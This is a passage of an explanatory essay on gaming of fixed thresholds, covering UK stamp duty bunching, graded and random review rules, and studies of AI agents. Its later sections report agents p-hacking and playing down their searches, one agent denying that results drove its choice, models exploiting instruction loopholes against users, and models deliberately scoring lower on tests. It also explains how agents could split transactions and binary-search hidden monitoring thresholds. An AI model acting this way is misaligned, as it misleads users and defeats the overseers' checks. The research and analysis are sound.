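A lottery also makes mistakes that a fixed threshold would not make if people didn't change their deposits. If the government wants to know about deposits above $10,000, a threshold drawn at random from between $0 and $20,000 misses 40% of the $12,000 deposits and reports 40% of the $8,000 ones. The lottery is worth using only if gaming causes more mistakes than the lottery does, so a monitor should first find out how common bunching and splitting are. Where few people respond to a threshold, as with many Pakistani wage earners near a tax notch, randomizing would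 mostly add errors.

The hardest problem is getting people to believe that the authority will stick to the lottery. In the example with two scores, nobody changes their score, so the designer can see exactly who is qualified. The designer could then judge everyone correctly by breaking its promise and rejecting everyone with a low score. But people who expected this would raise their scores in advance, and the scheme would collapse. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* proves that any randomized rule that is more accurate than the best fixed rule gives the designer a reason to abandon it after people have responded. The theory of optimal tax audits has the same weakness.

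An authority can make its promise more believable by giving up some control. The Belgian police planned their radar checks at least a month ahead, and in Chile the researchers set the unpredictable timetable, so inspectors could not go back to choosing convenient days. Software could draw its thresholds using a public source of random numbers that outsiders can check afterwards. The measurement itself could also be less precise, for example if the designer sees only a rough version of each score. Chance then affects who gets through even under a fixed threshold, and the designer can't cheat by using the exact scores because it doesn't have them.

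## Britain's change from stepped to graded stamp duty

On 4 December 2014, the UK government reformed stamp duty, the tax people in Britain pay when they buy a home. Overnight, it replaced a schedule in which the tax jumped at each price threshold with a graded one. The change is useful evidence on graded responses, even though crossing a stamp duty threshold raises a tax bill, while crossing one in a monitoring system can trigger an inspection.

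Under the old schedule, one rate applied to the whole price. Someone who bought a home for £250,000 paid 1%, or £2,500. At £250,001 the rate was 3%, so the buyer paid about £7,500.

Under the new schedule, each rate applies only to the part of the price inside its band. HMRC, the UK tax authority, published rates of 0% on the first £125,000, 2% from there to £250,000, 5% to £925,000, 10% to £1.5 million and 12% on the rest. The buyer of the £250,000 home still paid £2,500, but the next pound added only five pence, so the thresholds were now kinks instead of notches. Governments have since changed the lower bands temporarily, most recently with a cut that lasted until April 2025. The end of that cut added £2,500 to the bill for most buyers above £250,000, according to Tax Policy Associates' *Telegraph headline* (2026).

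Buyers paid the same or less in about 98% of purchases, according to OBR's *The impact of the reforms to the taxation of property transactions*, a note by the government's independent forecaster. HMRC's *Preliminary Assessment of the 2014 Residential SDLT Slice Reforms* (2016) put the cost at £657 million in the first year. The cost came from the lower rates the government chose, since a graded schedule can raise as much as a stepped one. HMRC calculated the figure by applying both schedules to the prices people paid after the reform. Some buyers who paid £255,000 would have bunched at £250,000 under the old schedule, and for that reason the true loss was probably smaller.

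### Sales just below the old steps

In *Housing Market Responses to Transaction Taxes*, Best and Kleven (2018) used records of every property sale in the UK from 2004 to 2012 and found that the tax strongly affected the price, number and timing of sales. In an early version of the study, they estimated its effect on prices at two to five times the tax. If that applies to the £5,000 jump at £250,000, some sellers took £10,000 to £25,000 less for their homes.

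Borbely (2021), in *Limiting the distortionary effects of transaction taxes*, measured the bunching in Scotland, where the same steps applied until December 2014. The method resembles the one used for Spanish firms, with bins £5,000 wide and an allowance for the round prices that buyers and sellers often agree on. The last column converts the estimates into pounds, as in the Spanish example.

| Threshold | Jump in tax | Sales in the £5,000 below it, compared with the number expected | Band that would normally contain the extra sales |
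|---|---|---|---|
| £125,000 | £1,250 | 1.5 times | £2,700 |
| £250,000 | £5,000 | 2.5 times | £9,400 |
| £500,000 | £5,000 | 2.8 times | £12,900 |
| £1 million | £10,000 | 2.8 times | £17,000 |

The estimate at £125,000 is the least reliable, because the curve fitted the surrounding prices poorly. Sales were missing from a range of £15,000 to £20,000 above each threshold. Borbely estimates that the steps cost £11.9 million a year in lost tax, or 22% of what these price ranges should have brought in.

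Figures for the wider UK market come mostly from companies. City AM's *Stamp duty thresholds have lost home sellers £260m since 2012* reported that the property website Zoopla counted 25,109 fewer sales than expected between £250,000 and £265,000 over about two years. Renshaw's *Stamp Duty threshold has devastating effect on sales Chancellor told* cited research for a property firm that found about ten times as many sales between £240,000 and £250,000 as between £250,000 and £260,000. That ratio overstates the tax's effect, since £250,000 is a popular round price anyway.

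The bands in the table are wider than the K/c model predicts. A seller who takes a pound off the price loses a pound, so a £5,000 jump in tax should draw in homes from up to about £5,000 above the threshold. In *The surprising power of tax stimulus to the housing market*, Best and Kleven point to buyers' shortage of cash as a reason, since buyers have to pay the tax out of savings at the time of purchase and generally can't add it to the mortgage.

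Suppose a buyer has £32,000 in savings and needs a 10% deposit. If the 1% rate had continued above £250,000, the deposit and tax together would have come to 11% of the price, and the buyer could have paid almost £291,000. At 3%, they come to 13%, and £32,000 covers that only up to a price of about £246,000. The buyer therefore cannot afford any price above the threshold and can pay at most £250,000, taxed at 1%. The £5,000 jump in tax at the threshold lowers the buyer's limit by about £41,000.

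Some of the missing sales never took place at any price. Hilber and Lyytikäinen (2017), in *Transfer Taxes and Household Mobility*, compared homeowners who thought their homes were worth slightly more or less than £250,000. Being above the threshold reduced the share who moved each year by an estimated 2.6 percentage points, from about 7%. The reduction was in short-distance moves to a more suitable home rather than moves for work.

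### What happened to the bunching

London sale prices reflected the reform within about five months. London Datastore, the Greater London Authority's statistics site, described a "huge spike" in sales just below £250,000 before the reform, and a clear change in the prices of homes sold in April and May 2015. It expected little effect on sales immediately after the reform, presumably because most of those buyers had already agreed a price. Buyers in Britain usually take under 60 days to go from first offer to ownership, so the new prices were very unlikely to appear in large numbers before February.

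Hilber and Lyytikäinen (2017), in *Stamp duty, mobility and the housing crisis*, also write that the reform removed the bunching below the old thresholds, but their data end in 2008, before the reform. The best measurements again come from Scotland, which had the new UK schedule for four months before introducing its own graded tax in April 2015. The Scottish rates change at £145,000, £250,000, £325,000 and £750,000.

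Borbely looked at sales from June 2015 to December 2017 and found no bunching at £145,000 or £325,000. At £250,000, which was a threshold under both systems, bunching was about 86% smaller than before. The old spike at £500,000 no longer stood out, although Borbely judged this from a chart and did not estimate it.

The exception is £750,000, where the excess was equivalent to a band about £6,300 wide. The marginal rate there rises from 10% to 12%, which adds only £100 to the tax on a home sold for £755,000. Many people are unlikely to have taken thousands of pounds off a price to save so little. Buyers and sellers were probably drawn to a round number that the tax schedule had made more prominent. Borbely suggests a similar explanation, though a separate allowance for multiples of £250,000 did not reduce the estimate.

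This is good evidence that removing a notch quickly removes most of the bunching, but it does not show that people stopped understating prices. On a £300,000 home, an extra pound on the price added three pence of tax before the reform and five pence afterwards, so buyers at that price now have slightly more reason to understate what they paid. But they no longer have a particular price to aim for, so any understatement would be spread over all prices, where the bunching method cannot detect it.

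Scotland also created a date threshold by announcing its tax in advance. The government published the final rates in January 2015, more than two months before they took effect. A buyer of a £1 million home saved £34,600 by completing on 31 March instead of 1 April. Borbely found unusually many sales above £333,000 that March. The UK reform of December 2014 had no such gap between announcement and start.

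Notches have since returned to stamp duty. In November 2017 the UK government introduced a relief for first-time buyers that disappears entirely above a maximum price. *The Stamp Duty Land Tax* (Castellanos, Hannon and Paz-Pardo, 2025) lists rates under which, since April 2025, a first-time buyer has paid £10,000 on a £500,000 home and £15,000 if the price is a pound higher. The reform had removed a jump of the same size, £5,000, at £250,000. A council tax surcharge on homes in England valued at over £2 million is due in April 2028, according to MPA's *Rising property prices push buyers over stamp duty thresholds*.

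### Two purchases instead of one

The graded schedule fails the splitting test, because splitting a purchase can lower the total tax. Ignoring the surcharge on additional homes, the tax on two purchases of £250,000 is £2,500 each, or £5,000 in total. The tax on one purchase of £500,000 is £2,500 on the first £250,000 plus 5% of the rest, or £15,000 in total, which is £10,000 more.

The reform removed the jump in tax, but for this pair of purchases, splitting saves exactly as much as it would have under the old schedule, which charged 3% of £500,000.

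Most buyers cannot divide a house, but some purchases are easy to split. A seller could offer a £500,000 house as two contracts, £400,000 for the building and £100,000 for most of the garden. At the ordinary rates, the buyer would pay £10,000 on the first contract and nothing on the second, which is £5,000 less than on a single contract.

Before the reform, British law already had a rule for adding related purchases together. Under the *Finance Act 2003*, purchases are "linked" if they form part of one scheme, arrangement or series between the same buyer and seller, or people connected with them. The buyer then owes tax on the total value, as HMRC's *Stamp Duty Land Tax* explains. The rule is meant to stop people from using the lower rates more than once, according to Tax Journal's *SDLT linked transactions*.

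The definition has no fixed period like the business day in the American cash rule, so a buyer cannot avoid it just by delaying the second purchase. But someone has to decide whether the two purchases belong to one scheme, which is much harder than checking two dates.

As long as small purchases are tax-free, the rule is needed whatever the rates, because a buyer could always divide a taxed purchase into untaxed pieces. Splitting would save no tax under a flat rate from the first pound, or under a rate that fell as the price rose. But a falling rate would tax cheap homes at the highest rate and give people a reason to combine purchases.

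### Kolber's argument for smooth laws

The law professor Adam Kolber argues for graded responses beyond tax. Kolber calls a law smooth if a small change in conduct makes a small change in the consequences, and bumpy if it can make a large one. Kolber (2016) contends in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* that the leading theories of punishment are smooth. If slightly worse conduct deserves slightly more punishment, a law that adds years in prison once conduct crosses a single line does not fit the theory behind it.

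Kolber (2020) argues in *Line Drawing in the Dark* that smooth laws also make mistakes less harmful. People often decide where to draw a legal line without considering how much depends on it, and when a lot does, a small error in placing the line can badly distort the outcome.

Suppose the right place for a stamp duty threshold had been £260,000 and the government set it at £250,000. That mistake would have cost the buyer of a £255,000 home £5,100 under the old schedule and £150 under the graded rates.

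Kolber separates this question from the choice between rules and standards. A standard can be bumpy. In a negligence case, a driver whom the court finds slightly too careless may owe full damages, while a slightly more careful driver owes nothing. The new stamp duty is as precise a rule as the old one, and the government still sets it in advance. A monitor can therefore remove a notch without leaving decisions to anyone's judgment.

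Many responses, such as a court's verdict, are yes or no. This limits the argument for smoothing, and Kolber accepts that some laws are hard to smooth. It doesn't defeat the argument, because a random threshold can make the chance of a yes change gradually, and a court that convicts can still adjust the severity of the sentence.

Grading also takes more work to administer, because the exact amount matters in every case, not only near the threshold. A teller who can see that a customer has roughly $3,000 in cash knows without counting it that it needs no report. If the response rose with every dollar, the teller would have to count the cash each time. Stamp duty avoided this problem because the contract already states the price, which the old tax also depended on. Few monitoring systems have such an exact figure.

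Finally, people may plan better around a clear threshold, because $10,000 is easier to remember than a schedule with five rates. Eisenberg, in *Discontinuities in Criminal Law*, lists predictability among the law's values, along with fairness and proportionality. But a published schedule is predictable too, since a home buyer can use it to calculate the exact tax.

The more serious loss is the safe area below a threshold, where people know nothing will happen to them. A graded response removes this area for everybody if it starts at the first dollar. Keeping a free band preserves it but requires a rule for adding linked transactions together, as stamp duty has.

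### Graded review in monitoring

A monitoring system can gradually vary the chance that somebody reviews a case or the time they spend on it. Italy does something similar with its reliability indices, which give high-scoring taxpayers lighter checks, but the indices use fixed cutoffs, so the checks still change abruptly at each one.

A bank could avoid the steps by making the chance of review rise smoothly with an account's risk score. If scores run from 0 to 100, for example, the chance of reviewing an account with score s could be (s/100)^4.

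| Score | Chance of review with a fixed threshold of 80 | Chance of review with the graded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 3% |
| 60 | 0% | 13% |
| 79 | 0% | 39% |
| 81 | 100% | 43% |
| 95 | 100% | 81% |

A customer who lowers their score from 81 to 79 avoids review under the fixed threshold, but reduces their chance of review by only four percentage points under the graded rule.

The graded rule also serves as below-threshold testing. If investigators find eight suspicious accounts among those they review at a score of 60, the bank can divide by the 13% chance of review and estimate that about 62 accounts at that score are suspicious. With a fixed threshold of 80, the bank could not make this estimate because it would not review any accounts that scored 60.

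Under this rule, investigators spend time on unpromising accounts and miss some of the worst ones. If 10,000 accounts scored 40, the rule would select about 256 of them, more than half of U.S. Bank's cap of 500 alerts a month. Varying the depth of review with the score would help. At five minutes each, those 256 reviews would take about 21 hours, leaving most of the investigators' time for longer reviews of accounts with high scores.

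Splitting remains a problem here too. Suppose a launderer divides the activity of an account that scores 80 between two accounts that score 40 each. The bank has about a 5% chance of reviewing at least one of them, compared with a 41% chance of reviewing the single account. Splitting is so effective because the chance of review rises steeply with the score, which also spares investigators from reviewing most low-scoring accounts.

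If the chance of review were s/100, the expected number of reviews would be the same with one account or two, but investigators would have to review 40% of accounts that score 40. A bank without enough investigators for this would need to score related accounts together, as HMRC taxes linked purchases together. Joint scoring would not have worked well against the syndicate at Commonwealth Bank, which kept its accounts in false names.

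## Experiments in which AI agents faced a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold does little harm if people ignore it, as many Pakistani wage earners did. AI agents, AI models that can take actions such as running code or filling in forms, may be less likely to ignore one.

An agent can game a threshold because a user told it to, because its training rewarded results that gaming improves, or because it concluded from the situation that one side of the threshold was better. Developers can train a model to refuse users who ask for gaming, and can change a reward that encourages it. It is harder to anticipate what a model will infer from an unforeseen situation. Experimenters know what they told an agent to do, but they rarely know what a company rewarded while training a commercial model, so they often can't tell whether the model is repeating a habit from training or responding to what it inferred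 from the situation.

### Simulated workers who moved income between years

Salesforce's AI Economist is a simulated economy in which the workers and the government both learn by trial and error, and the reward is public. *The AI Economist* (2020), the first paper about it, reported that the workers learned to avoid tax by varying their income from one tax period to the next. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) gave more detail in a later paper with the same title.

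In one version, four workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with each other and build houses for money. They differ in how much they earn from a house. Each run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the government sets the income tax rate for each bracket, and later shares out the revenue equally. Each worker is a neural network, and training rewards it for having more money after tax and for working less.

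*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the workers adapted to random taxes before the government started to learn. The workers therefore had practice with many different tax schedules.

On average, the government set the highest tax rates on income between 39 and 160 coins, and the lowest in the brackets just below and just above that range. High earners learned to alternate between high and low incomes. The table uses simpler, invented rates to show how this can reduce their tax. Both workers in the table earn 320 coins over two years.

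| Tax rates | Two-year tax on 160 coins each year | Two-year tax on 40 coins, then 280 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% up to 40 coins, 60% from 40 to 160, 10% above | 152 | 92 |
| 10% up to 40 coins, 30% from 40 to 160, 50% above | 80 | 104 |

Under the first schedule, the steady worker pays the 60% rate on 120 coins in both years. The alternating worker pays it only in the good year, when another 120 coins fall in the top bracket, which has a lower rate. Under the second schedule, those last 120 coins are taxed at the highest rate, so alternating leads to more tax. Zheng and colleagues saw no such gaming under a schedule with rising rates modelled on US federal income tax.

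The brackets create kinks, so these workers had no notch to avoid. They moved income from two years into one, which is the opposite of splitting. Slemrod ranks changes in timing as the way people most readily respond to tax, and the simulated workers found this response without knowing anything about real taxpayers.

Nobody told the workers to avoid tax, but their reward depended on money after tax, so training reinforced anything that lowered the bill, including this gaming. Nothing in the simulation could have taught them that a government might object. The government still did fairly well despite the gaming. With four workers, its tax schedule scored over 12% higher on the product of equality and productivity than a standard formula from tax theory.

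Later simulations used language models, whose training text includes a good deal about tax. In *LLM Economist* (2025), the models simulated workers with different personalities under a bracketed income tax. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language model set tax rates for simulated households, and its rates produced a better social outcome than three other tax systems. Both studies are mainly about designing good taxes, so they are weak evidence on whether language models would also learn to alternate their income.

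### AI analysts and the 0.05 threshold

The closest evidence on current models comes from statistics. Researchers often report a p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as strong as theirs if there were no real effect. By convention, a result is "significant" if its p-value is 0.05 or lower. A researcher who gets 0.06 may struggle to publish, which makes the threshold something like a notch. The researcher can then "p-hack" by trying other outcomes, subgroups and methods until one gives 0.04, and reporting only that one.

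McShane, Gal and Duhachek studied whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude treat results with p-values on either side of 0.05 as different in kind, as many researchers do. The models seem to have picked up the habit. McShane said in Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* that it "seems deeply embedded" in their answers.

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested whether agents act on this by giving them simulated data from a trial of an employment programme. The trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The agents could choose the outcome, the participants to include and the details of the method. The researchers asked for one "compelling, defensible finding" and encouraged the agents to explore the data and to discuss how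 exploratory the finding was.

An analyst who chose a single test in advance would get a significant result in about 5% of these datasets.

| Model | Datasets in which the agent reported a significant result |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Gunsilius and colleagues tested recent models, but not Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in early December 2026. The other experiments with research agents used older models.

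Running many tests would easily explain the high rates. Nine outcomes at two dates give 18 obvious tests. If these were independent, at least one would be significant in 60% of datasets (1 − 0.95^18), and about 76 independent tests would raise that to 98%. By their own count, the agents often ran several hundred. When Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected a significant finding for the number of tests they had run, the median number was between 312 and 378. If Opus searched as widely in its other runs, it must often have seen a significant result and reported something else.

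The agents were partly following instructions when they gamed the threshold, since the user wanted something compelling. But they mostly took "compelling" to mean significant, and nobody told them not to mention the search. It is unclear whether they interpreted the word that way because of a reward in training, the many published papers that make the same assumption, or reasoning about what the team would like.

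Most of the agents did not hide what they had done. Somewhere in the report, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all of their significant findings for multiple tests, and Luna corrected 58%. But they never returned the corrected p-value as the main result, and the opening of the report gave the corrected figure for only 7% to 25% of significant findings, depending on the model.

### Detecting the search by running the agent again

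Gunsilius and colleagues also gave GPT-6-Luna real data from a 1994 study of how a higher minimum wage in New Jersey had affected employment at fast-food restaurants. This time they asked the agent for the "most statistically compelling finding" it could justify, which came close to telling it to search.

On the full data, Luna reported that the higher wage had raised employment, with a p-value of 0.0252. The researchers then ran the agent about 3,000 more times, each time on a random selection of 150 of the 410 restaurants. Luna chose the original analysis again 12.6% of the time when it gave a p-value of 0.0252 or lower on the smaller sample, and 7.2% of the time when the p-value was higher.

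These rates are enough to correct the result. If the wage had no effect, the analysis would look this strong in 2.52% of samples. But Luna is more likely to report it in those samples, so among the samples where Luna reports it, the share that look this strong is

0.0252 × 0.126 / (0.0252 × 0.126 + 0.9748 × 0.072) = 0.043.

The corrected p-value is still just below 0.05, but the uncertainty from the limited number of reruns extends to 0.052. On the simulated trials, the same correction cut Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%.

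The p-values from the reruns bunched just below 0.05, much as Spanish firms bunched below €6 million. Luna got below 0.05 mainly by changing the analysis, for example by counting only full-time staff instead of all employees. It was at least twice as likely to choose a measure of employment when that measure gave the most significant result.

GPT-6.1-Sol reviewed the analyses without seeing their results and judged 98.5% of them methodologically sound. A reviewer who sees only one finished analysis doesn't know about the others, much like a bank teller who sees only one deposit of $9,500.

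### What made agents refuse

Given the same request about the restaurants, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the most significant result, writing that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". In the reruns, it was no more likely to choose its original analysis when the result was favourable. Disguising the data made almost no difference, which suggests that it wasn't relying on the famous answer from the 1994 study, although it named that study in 18.7% of its logs.

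This is the same model that reported significant findings in 74% of the trials with no effect. Perhaps the blunter request made the problem easier to recognise. The two tests used different data, so this is only a guess, but an earlier experiment is consistent with it. The documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying p-hacking, describes 640 sessions that Asher, Malzahn and colleagues ran with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex on data from four published papers that had found no effect. Both models refused an open request for significant results and called it misconduct, but complied when the request presented the same search as a way of reporting uncertainty. The researchers instructed the models to game the threshold in both cases and changed only the wording.

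According to the package's documentation, an agent asked for an upper bound should run the search, label the result as the best of many and report everything it tried. This seems better than refusing, because searching is a normal part of research, and the harm comes from presenting the best result as if it came from the only test.

Even directly instructing agents to favor a hypothesis may not change their analysis much. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), Claude Code and Codex, running on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In some runs, they were prompted to pick the result closest to that hypothesis from several defensible approaches. The share of significant negative estimates rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and both increases could easily be due to chance.

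In some runs, agents changed the standard of proof instead. One accepted a p-value of 0.10. In 5 of 20 runs with the instruction, Codex decided that the hypothesis was supported if either of two measures of immigration gave a significant result, compared with 1 of 20 runs without it. An analyst who also writes the conclusion has some control over what counts as success, whereas someone avoiding a cash report cannot raise the $10,000 threshold.

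### Hints about the answer somebody wants

Users can influence a search without asking for one. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models data on hospital mergers and prices. The data were simulated, so the correct answer was known. Some prompts hinted at which conclusion would be welcome. The models that were most accurate without a hint were often the ones that changed their conclusions most when given one.

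Allen and Peterson suggest that this trade-off may be hard to avoid. A model that can analyse the data in more ways has more ways to reach the answer somebody wants, and may also be better at detecting which answer that is. Training could make this worse if the people who rate a model's answers prefer ones that match their expectations. The model's apparent judgement of the situation would then partly be a habit that training had rewarded.

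Newer results on hints are more encouraging. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an experiment in which agents played someone for or against immigration before analysing its effect on support for welfare. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reported significant results that suited their role, but no agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna did. In the trials with no effect, agents using the stronger model from each company reported fewer significant findings than those using the weaker one, so greater ability does not always make this kind of gaming worse.

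But an agent that ignores a political hint may still look for a strong result. In another test, GPT-6-Luna worked for a fictional pro-immigration think tank that wanted to lead with its most compelling finding. Luna reported a finding unfavorable to the client, that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed. It had compared six outcomes and picked this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate". In its log, Luna called the comparison a "breadth check" and denied that the results had driven it. In the reruns, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose this analysis when the result was at least as strong as the original. An agent's own account of why it chose an analysis is therefore poor evidence that it did not search for a strong result.

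Hints can also affect how agents check other people's work. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested a prompt that encouraged agents to try alternative approaches and choose the one closest to the published result. When the published result could not be reproduced, accuracy fell to 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. The target was a published number rather than a threshold, but the agents had a similar reason to keep adjusting the analysis until it matched.

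### Loopholes in instructions and tax law

A threshold is a kind of loophole because it lets someone satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested models by giving them a goal and then an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. For example, a model's goal might be to keep as many files as possible when a user asks it to delete "some" of them. The user probably means a fair number, but deleting one or two would satisfy the wording.

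Commercial models and the stronger open ones found such ambiguities and used them to serve their own goal instead of the user's. They reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict between the two goals. The experimenters gave the models their goal but left them to find the loophole. This is better evidence than the AI Economist that a model can game a rule by understanding it, because the simulated workers in the AI Economist needed many rounds of trial and error.

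Some models, told that a high test score would have unwelcome consequences, have deliberately scored lower.

Tax law is a harder test because it runs to hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) asked language models to check American strategies for reducing tax, fill in missing steps and devise complete strategies from scratch. One model devised a strategy that appeared to be new. It did so on request, so the result doesn't show that a model would do the same unprompted while preparing somebody's tax return.

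The same ability could help the people who write the rules. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) looks for loopholes in tax law by combining language models with planning software, which searches for sequences of steps that reach a goal. Legislators could use such a tool on a draft law and close the gaps before taxpayers or their software find them.

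## What changes when AI agents probe thresholds and split transactions

The research agents that searched for significant p-values could run several hundred tests because another test took almost no effort. Splitting money has always taken more work. Waldemar Ratzlaf had to go from bank to bank and later enlist three other people.

### When an extra piece costs almost nothing

Large-scale splitting often depends on other people. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) describes "smurfs" as money mules who receive part of the money and pass it on to its destination. Somebody has to find each mule, explain the job and trust them with the money, and any mule may keep it or talk to the police.

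An AI agent that makes electronic payments can send thirty transfers almost as easily as three. It can also start copies of itself. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "millions of times easier" than stealing a human identity or creating a corporate one. They do not calculate the figure, but it is hard to dispute that copying is easier.

In the K/c model, if c falls tenfold, the band of people who gain by moving becomes ten times as wide. If an agent that keeps a firm's books cut c from 10 cents per euro to 1 cent, the earlier €200,000 band would widen to €2 million.

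The number of pieces worth splitting a sum into depends on the cost of each extra piece. The depositor who would pay $100 to avoid a report gains from making up to nine extra deposits at $10 each. If an extra transfer cost ten cents, the same person would gain from making up to 999 of them. With the original transfer, that makes 1,000 transfers, enough to move $10 million in pieces of $10,000.

Cheap splitting also changes who does it. Suppose a bank must report any transfer above $10,000, and 1,000 customers each have $12,000 to send.

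| Customers | What each would pay to avoid a report | Split if the second piece costs $10? | Split if it costs ten cents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950 with a mild dislike of paperwork | $2 | No | Yes |
| 40 who fear a tax audit | $20 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 launderers | $1,000 | Yes | Yes |

When each piece costs $10, the bank still reports 950 of the 1,000 customers, and one in five of those who split is a launderer. If the cost falls to ten cents, the bank reports nobody, and only one in a hundred of those who split is a launderer. The effort of splitting used to keep most honest people out of the group investigators had to search. A threshold that was tolerable with human customers could therefore stop being tolerable when AI agents do the splitting, even if the number of criminals stayed the same.

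A lower c also increases the drawbacks of the alternatives. The range of a random threshold has to be wider than K/c, so it would have to grow from €200,000 to €2 million. A graded response would have to rise ten times more slowly. In both cases the monitor would respond to many more small cases or leave many more large ones alone.

The best objection is that agents make only some parts of gaming a threshold easier. An agent cannot carry banknotes to a branch, so it is little help to someone trying to avoid the $10,000 cash report. Copying an agent doesn't create a second bank account, and the syndicate at Commonwealth Bank needed dozens of accounts in false names. A home seller who cuts the price by a pound to stay under a threshold still loses that pound. The person using the agent also risks prosecution, as they would without it.

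This objection is strong for cash and house sales but much weaker for electronic transfers, online claims and tax returns, where the main obstacle was the time it took a person. A payment company could discourage splitting by charging for each transfer. At $1 each, those 999 extra transfers would cost $999 to save $100, but every honest customer would pay the charge too.

### Finding a hidden threshold by trial

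Hiding the threshold gives little protection if people can test it cheaply and see the result. Suppose a fixed threshold lies somewhere between $0 and $10,240, and every trial shows whether the amount triggered a response. A trial at $5,120 rules out half the range whichever way it goes. The next trial halves what is left, and after ten trials the remaining range is

$10,240 / 2^10 = $10.

A range a hundred times as wide would need only seven more trials.

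People could always probe thresholds, but few deal with a monitor often enough, keep careful records or compare notes with strangers. Copies of an agent can do all three, and all of them can immediately use whatever one learns. Agents could therefore uncover a secret threshold quickly. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* dismisses secrecy as a practical solution partly because some information is bound to leak over time.

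Deliberate testing can also reveal more than watching. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* examines a form of partial secrecy in which the designer publishes a set of possible rules and uses one of them. Cautious people change their data only if the change would satisfy every rule in the set. When data was easy to change, simulated people who only observed past decisions could not identify the real rule well enough to exploit it, so they had to probe it deliberately.

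The search fails if the monitor withholds the outcomes, because after ten trials the range is still $10,240 wide. This is one reason to keep suspicious activity reports confidential. Secrecy prevents customers from learning which deposits made the bank suspicious, and it also stops a suspect from moving the money before investigators look at it.

But the bank may give signs other than the report, such as asking questions, holding a payment or closing the account. The customer can learn about the threshold from these, just as a clinic can learn a secret Medicare limit from denied claims. To keep its threshold hidden, a bank has to review some accounts without the customer noticing, or also hold some payments that did not cross the threshold.

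Delaying the outcome helps against one person who tries one amount at a time. If each result takes 30 days to appear, ten trials take 300 days, and a monitor that changes the threshold every quarter will have changed it three times. Delay alone does much less against many copies of an AI agent working at once, because they can try different amounts without waiting for each result. The monitor then has to limit the number of accounts or detect the sudden burst of trials. It has a fair chance of detecting the burst, since about half of the trials in such a search trigger a response.

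If the monitor draws a new threshold for every transaction, each outcome only gives information about a threshold that won't be used again. An agent can work out the range and the odds, but these don't need to be secret. Keeping a fixed threshold and adding occasional errors to the outcomes is a poor substitute. If 5% of the visible outcomes are wrong, an agent needs about 14 trials to find the threshold instead of ten, according to an information-theoretic estimate. The error rate would have to reach 40% to raise the number of trials above 300.

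#### When secrecy costs the monitor

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* that a monitor can do worse with a threshold that stays hidden than with a published one, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. They compare a published rule that people game with a secret rule that people try to learn and game. They call the extra error from secrecy the "price of opacity" and give a condition under which it is always positive, so the designer does better by publishing the rule.

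The earlier example with scores from 1 to 100 shows how this can happen. Qualified people with scores of 50 and 51 raised them to reach the published threshold of 52. If the designer hides the threshold and these people assume it is 50, they don't raise their scores and the software rejects them.

Out-of-date beliefs can cause similar errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and instead respond to a weighted average of past rules. Hiding the rule can multiply the worst-case limit on the designer's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects the weight people give to older rules. When γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times as high, though the actual number of mistakes may be much lower.

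A designer can also reveal part of a rule instead of publishing or hiding all of it. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of this research, describes work on revealing a rule gradually. The designer releases enough information for qualified people to pass but too little for unqualified people to game the rule.

These results matter most where honest people have to adjust to the rule, as loan applicants and clinics do. Honest bank customers don't have to do anything to avoid looking like launderers, so hiding an alert threshold from them does much less harm. Secrecy is therefore easier to justify in theory for banks, provided the bank can hide outcomes from someone with thousands of accounts.

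### Whose transactions to add up

An aggregation rule works only if the monitor can tell which pieces belong together. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how difficult this can be when accounts are easy to create. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models. The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and the developers could use those messages to train their own models.

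That comes to only about 670 exchanges per account. A single request, for example to analyse some data, looked harmless. Anthropic could see the pattern only when variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

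Anthropic linked accounts through shared payment methods and similarities in the timing and technical details of their requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity. Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts, tightened identity checks for the types of account that fraudsters used most, and begun sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers.

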